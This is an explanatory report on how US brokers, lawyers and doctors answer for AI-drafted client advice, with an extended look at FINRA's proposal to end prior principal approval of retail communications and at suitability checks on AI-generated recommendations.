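# Supervising AI-drafted client advice in regulated professions

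## Who answers for advice that an AI has drafted

Brokers, investment advisers, lawyers and doctors in the United States need a licence or registration to practise, and they answer for the advice they give under it. Many now use a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to write first drafts of emails to investors, summaries of contracts or replies to patients. Supervision is anything a professional, manager or firm does to find errors in these drafts before clients read them, or soon enough afterwards to put things right.

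Suppose an adviser at a US brokerage firm has just spoken by phone with a 63-year-old client about where to put $80,000 from a bank deposit that matures next week. The adviser's software transcribes the call and drafts a follow-up email that recommends a bond fund, describes the fund as free of sales charges and offers to place the order. The adviser reads the draft, changes the greeting and sends it.

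Drafting with AI is now ordinary office work. In June 2024, Morgan Stanley introduced a tool that writes up advisers' client meetings, according to InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms* (2024). *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, a guide for brokerages from the law firm Baker Donelson, lists drafting emails as a common use.

Suppose the email has two faults. First, the fund does carry a sales charge. Second, the client needs most of the money in the autumn to buy a house. The adviser wrote this down after a meeting in March, but nobody mentioned it on the call, so the software had no record of it.

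### The sender, the supervisor and the firm

The adviser signed off on the advice by pressing send. A sign-off is a licensed person's approval of a piece of work, and it makes that person or the firm answerable for it. The adviser is regulated by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own body for overseeing US brokerages, which can fine the adviser or suspend or bar them from the business. The client can claim compensation, usually in arbitration, a private hearing held instead of a court case.

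The adviser's supervisor has probably never seen the email. FINRA Rule 3110 (Supervision) requires a brokerage to assign each registered person to a qualified colleague who is responsible for supervising that person's activities. For many tasks, this colleague must be a principal, who holds a further registration to supervise others and approve communications. If FINRA brings a case against the supervisor, it alleges a failure to supervise reasonably, and the false statement about the sales charge is only evidence of that failure.

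The same rule requires firms to forbid supervisors from supervising their own activities, with an exception for firms too small to manage it. So the adviser's own reading of the draft, however careful, does not count as supervision under the rule. A firm's claim that a human reviews every AI draft can obscure this, because the reviewer is often the person who wanted the message sent.

The brokerage firm is also responsible. Under FINRA's Rule 3110, "final responsibility for proper supervision shall rest with the member", meaning the firm. Within the firm, FINRA looks first to senior business managers and supervisors. According to a 2022 notice reported in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022), it treats the chief compliance officer as an adviser to them, and charges that officer only if the firm had assigned the officer supervisory duties and the officer failed to carry them out reasonably.

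FINRA's supervision rule places no duty on the company that built the drafting tool, though the company may have contractual obligations to the brokerage.

### Three professions, one starting rule

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), FINRA reminds firms that the existing rules apply to a language model as they do to any other tool, whether the firm built the model, bought it or received it as a feature of software it already had. The notice expressly creates no new requirements, but in it FINRA tells firms to evaluate a tool before deploying it. A month earlier, in its answers to common questions about advertising, FINRA had said that a brokerage is responsible for what it sends out, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

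The legal profession reaches the same result by placing personal duties on managing and supervising lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts them, often with changes. Under Rule 5.1, lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the work of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside services. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, managing lawyers must set clear policies on its use, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff comply.

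Opinion 512 makes the amount of verification depend on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest, but still answers for every summary.

State bodies have mostly followed this line. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how existing obligations apply and creates no new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a guideline on diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. California has moved towards more explicit text. The State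 Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prepared at the state supreme court's direction, would add AI to the official comments on six rules, including the state's own 5.1 and 5.3. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reported on a bill that would regulate that use by statute. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented citations in filings, but no judge reads a letter of advice. One of the State Bar's proposed comments would require lawyers who cite legal authority to a client to verify that it exists and that the citation is accurate.

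Medicine has no close equivalent of Rule 3110. A doctor's accountability comes from the licence and from malpractice law. State medical boards grant the licence and can take it away. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), published by their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, sets out a common position that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". A physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Failure to apply human judgement to an AI's output is itself a breach of professional duty.

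To win a malpractice suit, the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, the four conditions listed in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. If a doctor sends a patient a wrong AI-drafted answer and the patient ignores it, there is no loss and therefore no claim, though a medical board could still act against the doctor. A patient who does have a claim can sue the employing hospital as well as the doctor, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Hospitals also have their own responsibility to validate and maintain the systems they install (Physicians Practice, 2026).

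| | Person who sends | Person who supervises | Firm or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broker | Fine, suspension or bar by FINRA; client's claim in arbitration | FINRA charge of failing to supervise reasonably | FINRA charge over its supervisory system; client's claim in arbitration |
| US lawyer | State discipline, up to loss of the licence; malpractice suit | State discipline under the state's version of Rule 5.1 or 5.3 | Malpractice suit; discipline of the firm itself in a few states |
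| US doctor | Action by the medical board against the licence; malpractice suit | Board action or suit, where a doctor oversees another clinician | Malpractice suit as employer; suit over an unvalidated system |

Using AI does not shift responsibility in any of these rows. Jurisdiction is probably part of the reason. The Federation of State Medical Boards says that medical boards regulate "only the licensed physicians that use those tools", and FINRA and the state bars likewise have power over their own members but not over software companies. A regulator that has power only over licence holders will hold them responsible, whether or not they are best placed to prevent the error.

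In May 2024, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained that a new federal rule on discrimination by algorithms left the clinician alone liable. He also objected to the medical boards' principles. Law360 reported that he proposed holding responsible whoever is best positioned to mitigate the harm. As an argument about prevention, this is hard to rebut, since a doctor cannot repair a flaw in a model. However, many software vendors' contracts require a physician's sign-off and broadly disclaim the vendor's own liability, according to an interview in Medical Economics (2026). The sign-off then protects the vendor even if the doctor checked nothing.

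The starting rule also depends on somebody signing the advice. In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a workgroup on regulating medical AI, particularly tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

None of these duties is a guarantee. A brokerage's supervisory system must be "reasonably designed", a supervising lawyer must make "reasonable efforts", and a doctor must meet the standard of care. A supervisor with a sensible system can miss the email about the bond fund without breaking any rule, and the client will still have paid the sales charge.

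### Three places to put the check

Pre-use approval requires a qualified person to approve each item before a client sees it. The adviser's email did not need a principal's approval, because FINRA's rules treat a written message to one client as correspondence. If the adviser had sent the same text to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it would have become a retail communication, and a principal would normally have had to approve it first. FINRA proposed loosening that requirement in 2026. Pre-use approval can stop a single bad message if the reviewer has the facts needed to recognise the problem. A principal with a fee schedule could have caught the sales charge, but a reviewer who had not read the notes from March would probably have missed the house purchase.

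In sampling review, someone checks a selected share of items, usually after they have gone out. A brokerage that does not review all correspondence in advance must train staff in its procedures, document the training and follow up with surveillance. For each message the firm does review, Rule 3110 requires a record of the reviewer, the date and any action on a significant problem. It also states a principle that applies well beyond brokerage: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Sampling misses errors outside the sample. If the reviewer finds the false statement in time, the firm can warn the client before the order goes through; otherwise, it can refund the charge. The larger benefit is to later clients, because one such discovery can lead the firm to a fault that the tool repeats.

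The remaining place to supervise is the drafting tool. System-level supervision means testing, limiting and monitoring the tool rather than checking single drafts. For example, the firm could allow the tool to mention sales charges only by copying them from the current fee schedule. This would remove most sales charge errors from every adviser's emails at once. It would not help the client who plans to buy a house unless the firm also gave the tool access to the adviser's notes.

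FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the 2026 edition of its annual oversight report, covers such measures. They include testing for accuracy and reliability, logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people regularly check what the model produces. FINRA offers these as things firms "may want to consider". Baker Donelson thinks examiners will ask for them. That may be right, but the binding duty is still the general one to have a reasonably designed system.

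### How a sign-off can fail

Pre-use approval and sampling both depend on a person noticing what is wrong with a draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. The adviser commits a commission error by following the draft where it is wrong, for example by sending an incorrect claim about sales charges with the fee schedule open on the other screen. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the adviser knew about the house in March and would have raised it in an email written from scratch, but the draft did not mention it and read as complete. Good prose makes both errors more likely. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that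 a fluent and coherent recommendation reduces the effort a reader puts into forming an alternative.

The extreme form of this tendency is the rubber stamp, a sign-off given without the checking that could have changed the outcome. *Beyond Automation* describes the clinician in this position as a "procedural confirmer of machine output", and adds that nobody can meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. Laziness is only one cause. A conscientious adviser with 200 drafts to clear in a morning will rubber-stamp most of them. The click and the log entry look the same whether or not the adviser checked the draft, and an adviser who signs is equally answerable in both cases.

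A working review differs from a rubber stamp in its detection rate, the share of errors in the drafts that the reviewer catches. If a month's drafts contain 20 errors and the adviser corrects 14, the detection rate is 70%, and the other six are escaped errors, which reach clients. The firm can count the 14 corrections in its records but does not know that there were 20 errors, so a log full of corrections could mean a detection rate of 90% or 30%.

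The accountability rules determine who answers for the email about the bond fund, and they give that person a reason to read it carefully. They don't show how often the people who answer for AI drafts catch the errors in them.

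## US brokerage: the proposal to stop approving every message in advance

Regulatory Notice 26-14 (FINRA, 2026) mainly proposes that US brokerage firms should no longer need a principal's approval for every mass message before it goes out. Firms must currently send certain advertisements and other mass messages to FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. The notice also reports that, from 2023 to 2025, FINRA's reviewers judged 24% of the messages that firms filed before using them to be noncompliant, and 10% of those that firms filed afterwards.

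### The present rule

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, separates correspondence from retail communications at 25 retail investors in 30 days. Anyone who is not an institution counts as a retail investor, even without an account, so an email to 30 strangers is a retail communication, just like an email to 30 clients. Messages sent only to institutions, such as government bodies, other brokerages and the larger workplace retirement plans, have their own category and looser rules.

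A qualified principal must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm then keeps a copy, the dates of use, the principal's name and the date of approval, none of which shows what the principal checked.

Several kinds of retail communication need no prior approval, including posts on interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms supervise these as they would correspondence. In its answers to common questions, FINRA counts general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts as non-promotional. A notice telling members of a workplace retirement plan which funds will replace the old ones normally needs no prior approval. If it carries a headline promoting the new funds, the firm normally has to file it with FINRA, so a principal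 must approve it first. A language model can trigger these requirements by adding one promotional sentence to a factual notice.

Firms have to file only some retail communications with FINRA. They file messages about mutual funds and certain other products within 10 business days after first use. During its first year, a new firm must file anything it publishes widely at least 10 business days before first use. Any firm must also file that far in advance when it advertises a fund with a ranking or comparison devised by the fund company or an affiliate, and it must hold the advertisement back until it has made any changes FINRA asks for.

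Most of what a drafting tool writes for an adviser, including meeting follow-ups and answers to questions, is correspondence, like the email about the bond fund. A principal does not have to review these messages before the client receives them. According to FINRA, a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them.

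Personalised drafting makes the counting harder, because the definitions in Rule 2210 do not specify how much two messages must differ to be separate communications. Suppose a tool writes 400 emails recommending the same fund, each with a paragraph about the recipient's circumstances. A principal must approve the emails in advance if they are one communication, but not if they are 400 pieces of correspondence.

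Rule 3110 requires firms to have procedures for identifying correspondence that contains complaints or customers' instructions, concerns funds and securities, or covers subjects that other rules require the firm to review. A registered principal must review this correspondence and may delegate parts of the work to unregistered staff, but remains responsible for it. FINRA lets each firm decide, based on risk, how much other correspondence to review, and the firm may review it after it is sent, although a small sample can easily miss a rare error.

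Under Rule 3110, merely opening a message does not count as review, but the rule does not define how much reading is enough. This leaves unclear whether a principal could scroll through the bond fund email in four seconds and click "reviewed". The firm's records must show who prepared each outgoing message, but the rule does not require a note that software wrote the first draft.

### What firms would decide for themselves

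FINRA's proposal, published on 9 July 2026, would require each firm to write procedures to determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to make messages comply with the content standards. A firm that let some messages go out without prior review would take on the training and surveillance duties that already apply to correspondence. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out these duties and show it to FINRA on request.

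FINRA took most of this from the existing standard for messages to institutions. A retired teacher would therefore receive advertising under much the same supervision as a pension fund that employs its own analysts. To adapt the standard to the public, FINRA added eight factors for firms to consider:

1. the nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or adviser is with it;
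2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including people paid to contribute to it or who endorse it;
3. whether the message recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services;
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or individual;
6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
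7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with particular products, services or methods, as found in reviews by the firm or a regulator.

No factor on the list makes prior approval compulsory. A firm that wanted to send the bond fund recommendation to 500 people would have to consider that it was a recommendation, and a cautious firm would probably still approve it in advance. The list is open-ended, but it does not include the use of AI, the volume of messages or the error rate of the tool that wrote them.

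The factor on the preparer's qualifications fits AI badly, since a language model has none. FINRA suggests that firms look instead at the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), in its comment on the proposal, similarly asks that the factor apply to the reviewer when AI wrote the message. The council issues professional credentials and acknowledges that it would benefit from a rule giving weight to credentials. Its argument holds even without credentials, because the reviewer's skill is what protects the client when software does the writing.

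FINRA gives two main reasons for the change: social media and AI. The present rule treats a fixed post differently from a live exchange, and most social media posts now have features of both. Firms also find it hard to tell which standard applies to an AI-generated message, because that depends on how widely they distribute it and whether it promotes anything. These difficulties are "compounded by the potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications".

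FINRA does not quantify that volume, but suppose a firm has 300 advisers who each publish two promotional posts a week, and a principal needs four minutes to check each post. Checking the 600 posts takes 40 hours, one principal's working week. If AI lets each adviser publish ten posts a week, the firm has 3,000 posts and needs five principals. With only one, each post gets 48 seconds. The firm can still record an approval for every post, but many will be approved without a proper check.

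Some firms also want software to review messages, and commenters told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval is hard to reconcile with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve them. FINRA accepts that generative tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system, provided that firms vet, test and monitor them. It refers firms to its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, for details. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, presented regular testing and monitoring as something firms should do, although FINRA had offered such measures only for consideration. In the notice, FINRA likewise says only that firms "may consider" governance frameworks to deal with invented facts and other failures.

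Ending prior approval of every message looks like the weakest part of FINRA's proposal. Prior approval is a definite step, so an examiner can see whether a firm has skipped it. A firm that gave it up would have to show training, surveillance and follow-up, but FINRA sets no error rate that a drafting or reviewing tool must meet first. In the same notice, FINRA asks firms how they currently supervise AI-generated messages and what human oversight they use, answers that would have been useful before it drafted the rule.

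The content standards would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use, and approve messages before firms file them with FINRA. But many filings are due only after first use. As FINRA describes the change, a firm could apparently publish a fund advertisement on Monday and have a principal approve it the following week, just before filing.

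The notice would also remove detailed requirements for retail communications that recommend securities. These communications must currently disclose, for example, whether the person who prepared them has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced, while the separate duty to act in a retail customer's best interest would continue to cover recommendations. Reviewers would lose a useful check, because a principal or a program can check for a specific disclosure much more reliably than for overall balance.

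### Faults in messages that principals had approved

While preparing the proposal, FINRA counted the filings its rules had required from 2023 to 2025, all of which its staff had reviewed. The count excluded voluntary filings.

| Filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use, total | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| of which first-year filings by new firms | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
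| of which fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |
| Filed after first use, total | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |
| of which other investment company messages | 150,295 | 14,479 | 10% |

Each filing must name the principal who approved the message and give the date of approval. So over three years, principals approved roughly 18,000 messages that FINRA's reviewers then found to break the rules in some way.

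New firms account for the gap between the 24% noncompliance rate for messages filed before use and the 10% rate for those filed after. Without new firms' first-year filings, the pre-use group shrinks to 3,206 messages, of which about 190 were noncompliant. That rate, 6%, is lower than the rate for messages filed after use, so the gap does not mean that principals check less carefully when FINRA will see a message before the public does.

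The share of faulty drafts that principals catch is harder to work out from these figures. For example, two firms might each file 100 messages, ten of them faulty, after one principal corrected two of 12 faulty drafts and the other corrected 40 of 50. FINRA would record a 10% fault rate for both firms, although one principal caught 17% of the faulty drafts and the other 80%. Firms could count the corrections by comparing the drafts that principals received with the versions they approved.

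FINRA found 889 of 1,295 messages from new firms noncompliant after principals had reviewed them. If all 1,295 drafts were faulty when they reached a principal, the principals corrected at most 406, or 31%. If some drafts were sound to begin with, the share was lower. This estimate applies only if principals corrected bad drafts rather than rejecting them, and it gives no credit to a principal who fixed four errors in a message but missed a fifth. Even with those allowances, this is a poor result for a safeguard that depends on a qualified person's signature.

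New firms file a different mix of material because they must file everything they publish widely for their first year, whereas established firms mostly file advertising for particular products. FINRA takes the 69% as evidence that its first-year reviews are useful, and wants them to last longer in practice. The year now starts when a firm's membership takes effect, but new firms took an average of 111 business days, or about five months, to make their first filing. Under the proposal, the year would start with that filing. New firms would gain the freedom to decide which messages their own principals approve, but FINRA would still check their widely published messages in advance, as it did when it found the 889 faults.

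The totals are limited evidence about human approval in general, because the filings are not a random sample of retail communications. Fund messages make up 87% of those filed after use, and a few firms supply most of the material. The 593 firms averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight. Firms may take more care over messages they know FINRA will read, but FINRA requires filing for products it regards as needing closer attention, and those may be harder to describe correctly. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

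FINRA calls any filing noncompliant if it is not fully compliant, whether the violation is substantive or technical, so a noncompliant filing is not necessarily harmful. Its staff commonly raise false or misleading language, inadequate disclosure of risk and the presentation of performance, any of which could cost a client money. But the notice does not separate these problems from slips in format or wording, so a false claim that a fund has no sales charge may count the same as a technical defect that would mislead nobody. The reviewers can also be wrong, and FINRA asks firms in the same notice whether they find its review letters "useful, accurate and material".

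The biggest gap in the data is that there is no fault rate for messages sent without approval to use as a comparison. Firms do not file correspondence, and the notice does not give a rate. If it were 12%, prior approval would be making very little difference, and if it were 40%, dropping approval would be reckless. Nor is it possible to tell from the figures which messages AI wrote. FINRA concedes that oversight of some messages may decline but expects no "material loss of investor protections", which may be right but cannot be confirmed or ruled out from its data.

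The data do allow a test of FINRA's proposal on fund rankings, and they support it less than FINRA claims. FINRA proposes that firms file advertisements containing these rankings within 10 business days after first use instead of before it, partly because only 13% were noncompliant, compared with 24% of all pre-use filings. But new firms produced most of that 24%. The better comparison is with other fund messages, which firms already file after use. About 10% of those were noncompliant, a somewhat lower rate than for the ranking advertisements.

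The 176 noncompliant rankings come to only about 59 a year, and FINRA's review now stops each of them before publication. Under the proposal, the public would see them immediately. A firm could take 10 business days to file, and FINRA's reviews of post-use filings averaged 15 business days in 2025, so a misleading ranking could stay public for about five weeks. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false information in that time but considers the risk low. That assessment depends on its staff maintaining their present speed while AI increases the amount they have to read. In 2023, the same reviews took 38 business days.

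### Comments and current status

Supporters of the proposal argue mainly about staffing. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*, points out that advisers and outside contributors can now produce far more content than advertising compliance teams have people to read. A risk-based approach would let those teams concentrate on the messages most likely to do damage. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal who would do some of the approving, also prefers this approach to uniform prior review in *Sean Mannello Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*. The argument is strong if a principal has 48 seconds per post, because ten minutes spent on a complicated product will probably prevent more harm than ten minutes spread over a dozen routine posts.

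The proposal works only if the firm can tell in advance which messages are risky, but even a routine post can contain a false statement about charges. Collins supports the concept but asks FINRA for more guidance on how to carry out and document risk-based supervision.

Arroyave, in *Jaime Arroyave Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*, also strongly supports the change but thinks FINRA has paid too little attention to capturing messages, which a firm must do before anyone can review them. Capture matters more once review happens after sending. The present rule requires an adviser to bring a promotional post to a principal before publishing it. Under after-the-fact surveillance, a post on a channel the firm does not record never reaches a reviewer, and nobody notices it is missing.

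Gupta makes a more basic criticism in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*. Gupta works on model risk, which involves testing the quantitative models that financial firms rely on, and argues that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages, rather than about the choice between prior approval and risk-based review.

There is a good case for this with mass messages. A firm can test for their typical faults, such as a wrong fee or a missing risk warning, and correct them in the tool. Mass messages also depend less on a client's private circumstances, such as the planned house purchase that the bond fund email did not account for. FINRA would therefore relax human approval where system-level supervision is most likely to work in its place. Individual advice, where a tool is more likely to lack the decisive fact, already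 goes out without a principal's prior approval.

These five commenters broadly favour the change or want it to go further on technology, but five letters are not a fair sample of opinion. State regulators and investors' lawyers have been more wary of FINRA's wider effort to modernise its rules. The state regulators' association, NASAA (2025), wrote in response to an earlier, more general notice that any changes should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. Ending a universal approval requirement is hard to describe as narrow. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokerages, opposed a separate amendment to Rule 2210 that allows more projections of future performance, citing the industry's longstanding view that such projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

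The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees FINRA, approved the projections amendment anyway. Almazora (2026) reported the decision in October in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, adding that brokerages would soon be able to share targeted returns. Under a general ban on forecasts, a reviewer mainly has to spot them. Once some are allowed, the reviewer also has to judge whether each one qualifies, which takes more time and skill. Performance data is one of the eight risk factors, so firms would at least have to consider keeping prior approval for messages that contain forecasts.

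The best argument against the proposal is that some clients may already have bought the product by the time surveillance finds a misleading advertisement. FINRA bases its case on the burden of approving everything, and advance approval does protect clients less when the principal is overwhelmed. But no rule requires a firm to publish 3,000 posts a week, so it could also reduce the load by publishing less or hiring more principals.

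Comments on Notice 26-14 closed on 11 September 2026. To change the rule, FINRA must file a proposal with the SEC and get its approval. The SEC announced FINRA's filing for the projections amendment in February 2026 and approved it by late October, about eight months later. Until the SEC approves a change, a principal must keep approving retail communications in advance. Even afterwards, a firm could continue to approve every message in advance if it found this cheaper or more suitable than building a risk-based system.

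## Investment recommendations: checking that the advice suits the client

A US broker can send one client a written recommendation without a principal's prior approval, but must have good reason to believe that the investment fits that client. This duty, traditionally called suitability, requires an adviser to recommend only what fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. In US brokerage, a duty to act in the customer's best interest has largely replaced it for retail clients. A broker who sends an AI draft that contains no false statements can still breach either duty, because the breach depends on facts about the client that the draft may leave out.

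### What the law requires of a recommendation

In the United States, the duty comes from Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 federal rule. It applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to someone who will use the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest*, a guide for firms, divides the duty into four obligations, covering disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance procedures.

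The care obligation governs the content of the advice. In the government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, it has three parts:

1. The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of the recommendation, and reasonably believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers.
2. The broker must reasonably believe that it is in the best interest of this particular customer, and must not put the broker's or the firm's interest first.
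3. If the broker recommends a series of transactions, they must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks right in isolation.

A firm can research a product once for all its clients, but it needs to check separately whether the product suits each one. To spot excessive trading, a reviewer also needs the account's history. Suppose a tool drafts an email every two months recommending that a client with a $100,000 account switch funds, always with a sensible reason, and each switch costs 1.5%. A reviewer who reads only one of these emails sees a $1,500 charge, but six switches cost about $9,000 a year, so the investments have to earn about 9% before the client makes any money.

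To judge what suits a customer, the broker has to consider the customer's investment profile. This includes age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, risk tolerance, time horizon (how long the customer can leave the money invested) and liquidity needs (how much cash the customer may want at short notice). The profile also includes anything else the customer discloses in connection with a recommendation, so a remark on the phone can become part of it even if nobody types it into a form. In a bulletin for brokers and investment advisers, SEC staff add that the professional should consider reasonably available alternatives.

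The EU has kept the older term, "suitability". Its main investment law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), requires firms to assess suitability, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets out how. The firm must collect enough information to judge whether the investment meets the client's objectives and whether the client could bear the losses and has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. When a firm gives advice through an automated or semi-automated system, its responsibility for the assessment "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". The UK kept this sentence when it left the EU, and changed the rest of the article mainly to refer to British conduct rules. *Automated advice*, an entry in the online rulebook of the EU insurance regulator, EIOPA, contains the same principle for insurance-based investments.

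Regulation Best Interest, the American rule, has no such sentence about automation. This probably matters little, because the rule places the duty on the broker and the firm however they prepare the advice.

The European text is more specific in other respects. A firm must not make a recommendation if it can't obtain the information it needs or if none of its products suits the client. It must consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. Before recommending a switch, it must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. A drafting tool that always produces a recommendation is poorly suited to these rules, which sometimes require the firm to make none.

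### An accurate email that is wrong for the client

Suppose a 71-year-old client has $120,000 in cash after selling a plot of land. The broker's drafting tool reads the client's profile form and writes an email recommending a fund that lends money against commercial property. The email makes these points:

- The fund has paid about 6.5% a year after fees, compared with 4.5% on two-year US Treasury notes.
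- Its price has moved less than the stock market.
- No exchange lists the fund, but each quarter it offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares.
- The client has asked for income and accepts moderate risk.

All of this is true, but in 20 months the client has to pay $120,000 to move into a retirement community that is still under construction. The client has put down a $15,000 deposit and will lose the deposit and the place if the payment is late. The broker heard about this on the phone in the spring, but the profile form is three years old and gives a time horizon of more than ten years.

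The client could miss the payment if many investors want to leave the fund in the quarter when it is due. Suppose they ask to sell 25% of the fund's shares and the fund buys back 5%, one-fifth of what each investor requested. The client asks for $120,000, receives $24,000 and is $96,000 short. If demand stays at that level and the client asks for the remainder each quarter, the next three payments are $19,200, $15,360 and $12,288. Nine months after the deadline, the client has received $70,848 in total and has lost the place in the retirement community, although the rest of the money may be safe in the fund.

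The client takes this risk for an extra two percentage points of income a year, or $4,000 on $120,000 over the 20 months.

Suppose the broker sends the same email to a second client, who has to make the same payment but also owns $400,000 of Treasury notes. The recommendation may be suitable for this client, because the payment can come from the notes. A reviewer who sees only the two identical emails has to approve both or reject both, and will be wrong about one of them. Neither slower reading nor better knowledge of property funds would help. The line about quarterly buybacks should prompt a good reviewer to ask when the client needs the money, but the answer is in other records.

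| What the reviewer needs to see | What it shows about the first client |
|---|---|
| Profile form, with its date | Time horizon of more than ten years, recorded three years ago |
| Notes of recent calls and meetings | $120,000 due in 20 months |
| Other holdings, including those at other firms | A house and a monthly pension, but no other cash |
| Alternatives | Treasury notes that mature before the payment is due, for about $4,000 less income |
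| Costs, and what the broker earns | The fund charges 2% a year and its manager pays the broker $3,600; the notes pay the broker almost nothing |

The form is the most dangerous item here. The tool wrote the email from the form, so a conscientious reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree. The comparison makes the approval look well founded but adds no protection. European firms may rely on what a client has told them unless they know, or ought to know, that it is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm whose own adviser took the call in the spring would struggle to use that defence.

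EU rules give the client one more chance to catch the mistake. The firm must give retail clients a suitability report explaining how the recommendation meets their objectives and circumstances, including the length of the investment. A client who reads "suitable for your horizon of more than ten years" may well object. This check only works if the client reads the report critically, and a language model can write a persuasive report from the same outdated form.

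A firm could give the tool access to call notes and also require the broker to enter the date and size of the client's next large expense before the tool writes anything. The model may still use these facts poorly. Vereckey, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that AI financial advice is often sensible about saving and diversification but fails to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment.

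Other faults are invisible even to a reviewer who has the client's whole file. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that language models gave different investment advice when researchers randomly changed the gender label on otherwise identical questions. The label accounted for one-third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in how they wrote their questions accounted for the rest. Differences in advice between groups, such as men and women or people with more and less financial knowledge, added up to 4–5% of wealth at retirement. A slightly cautious portfolio for a 40-year-old woman looks reasonable by itself, so to find the bias, the firm has to run the same case through the tool twice with only the gender label changed.

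### A test of the banker's final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what a human reviewer adds to AI investment advice. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans.

The AI was a neural network that estimated a borrower's chance of defaulting. It was not a language model and wrote no text. The researchers trained it on roughly a million past loans from a lending platform, using seven facts about each: the amount, length, interest rate and monthly payment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. It rated the risk of each new loan on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. Its default predictions were right for 73% of loans in a test set.

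In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches each judged ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave a risk rating and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave both again. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of accepting a yes or no. Each banker could earn €10 for each correct recommendation in two randomly chosen judgements. The session took about ten minutes, or roughly 30 seconds per judgement.

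The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw its rating and in 70% afterwards. Their final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the bankers the final say did not compromise quality. That is a fair summary, though a sample of 27 bankers and 24 loans is too small to rule out a modest harm or benefit.

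The 30% disagreement rate and the three-point gap allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers' changes helped. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. In 100 recommendations, they disagreed on 30. To finish three behind the AI, the bankers must have corrected it 13 or 14 times and wrongly overruled it 16 or 17 times.

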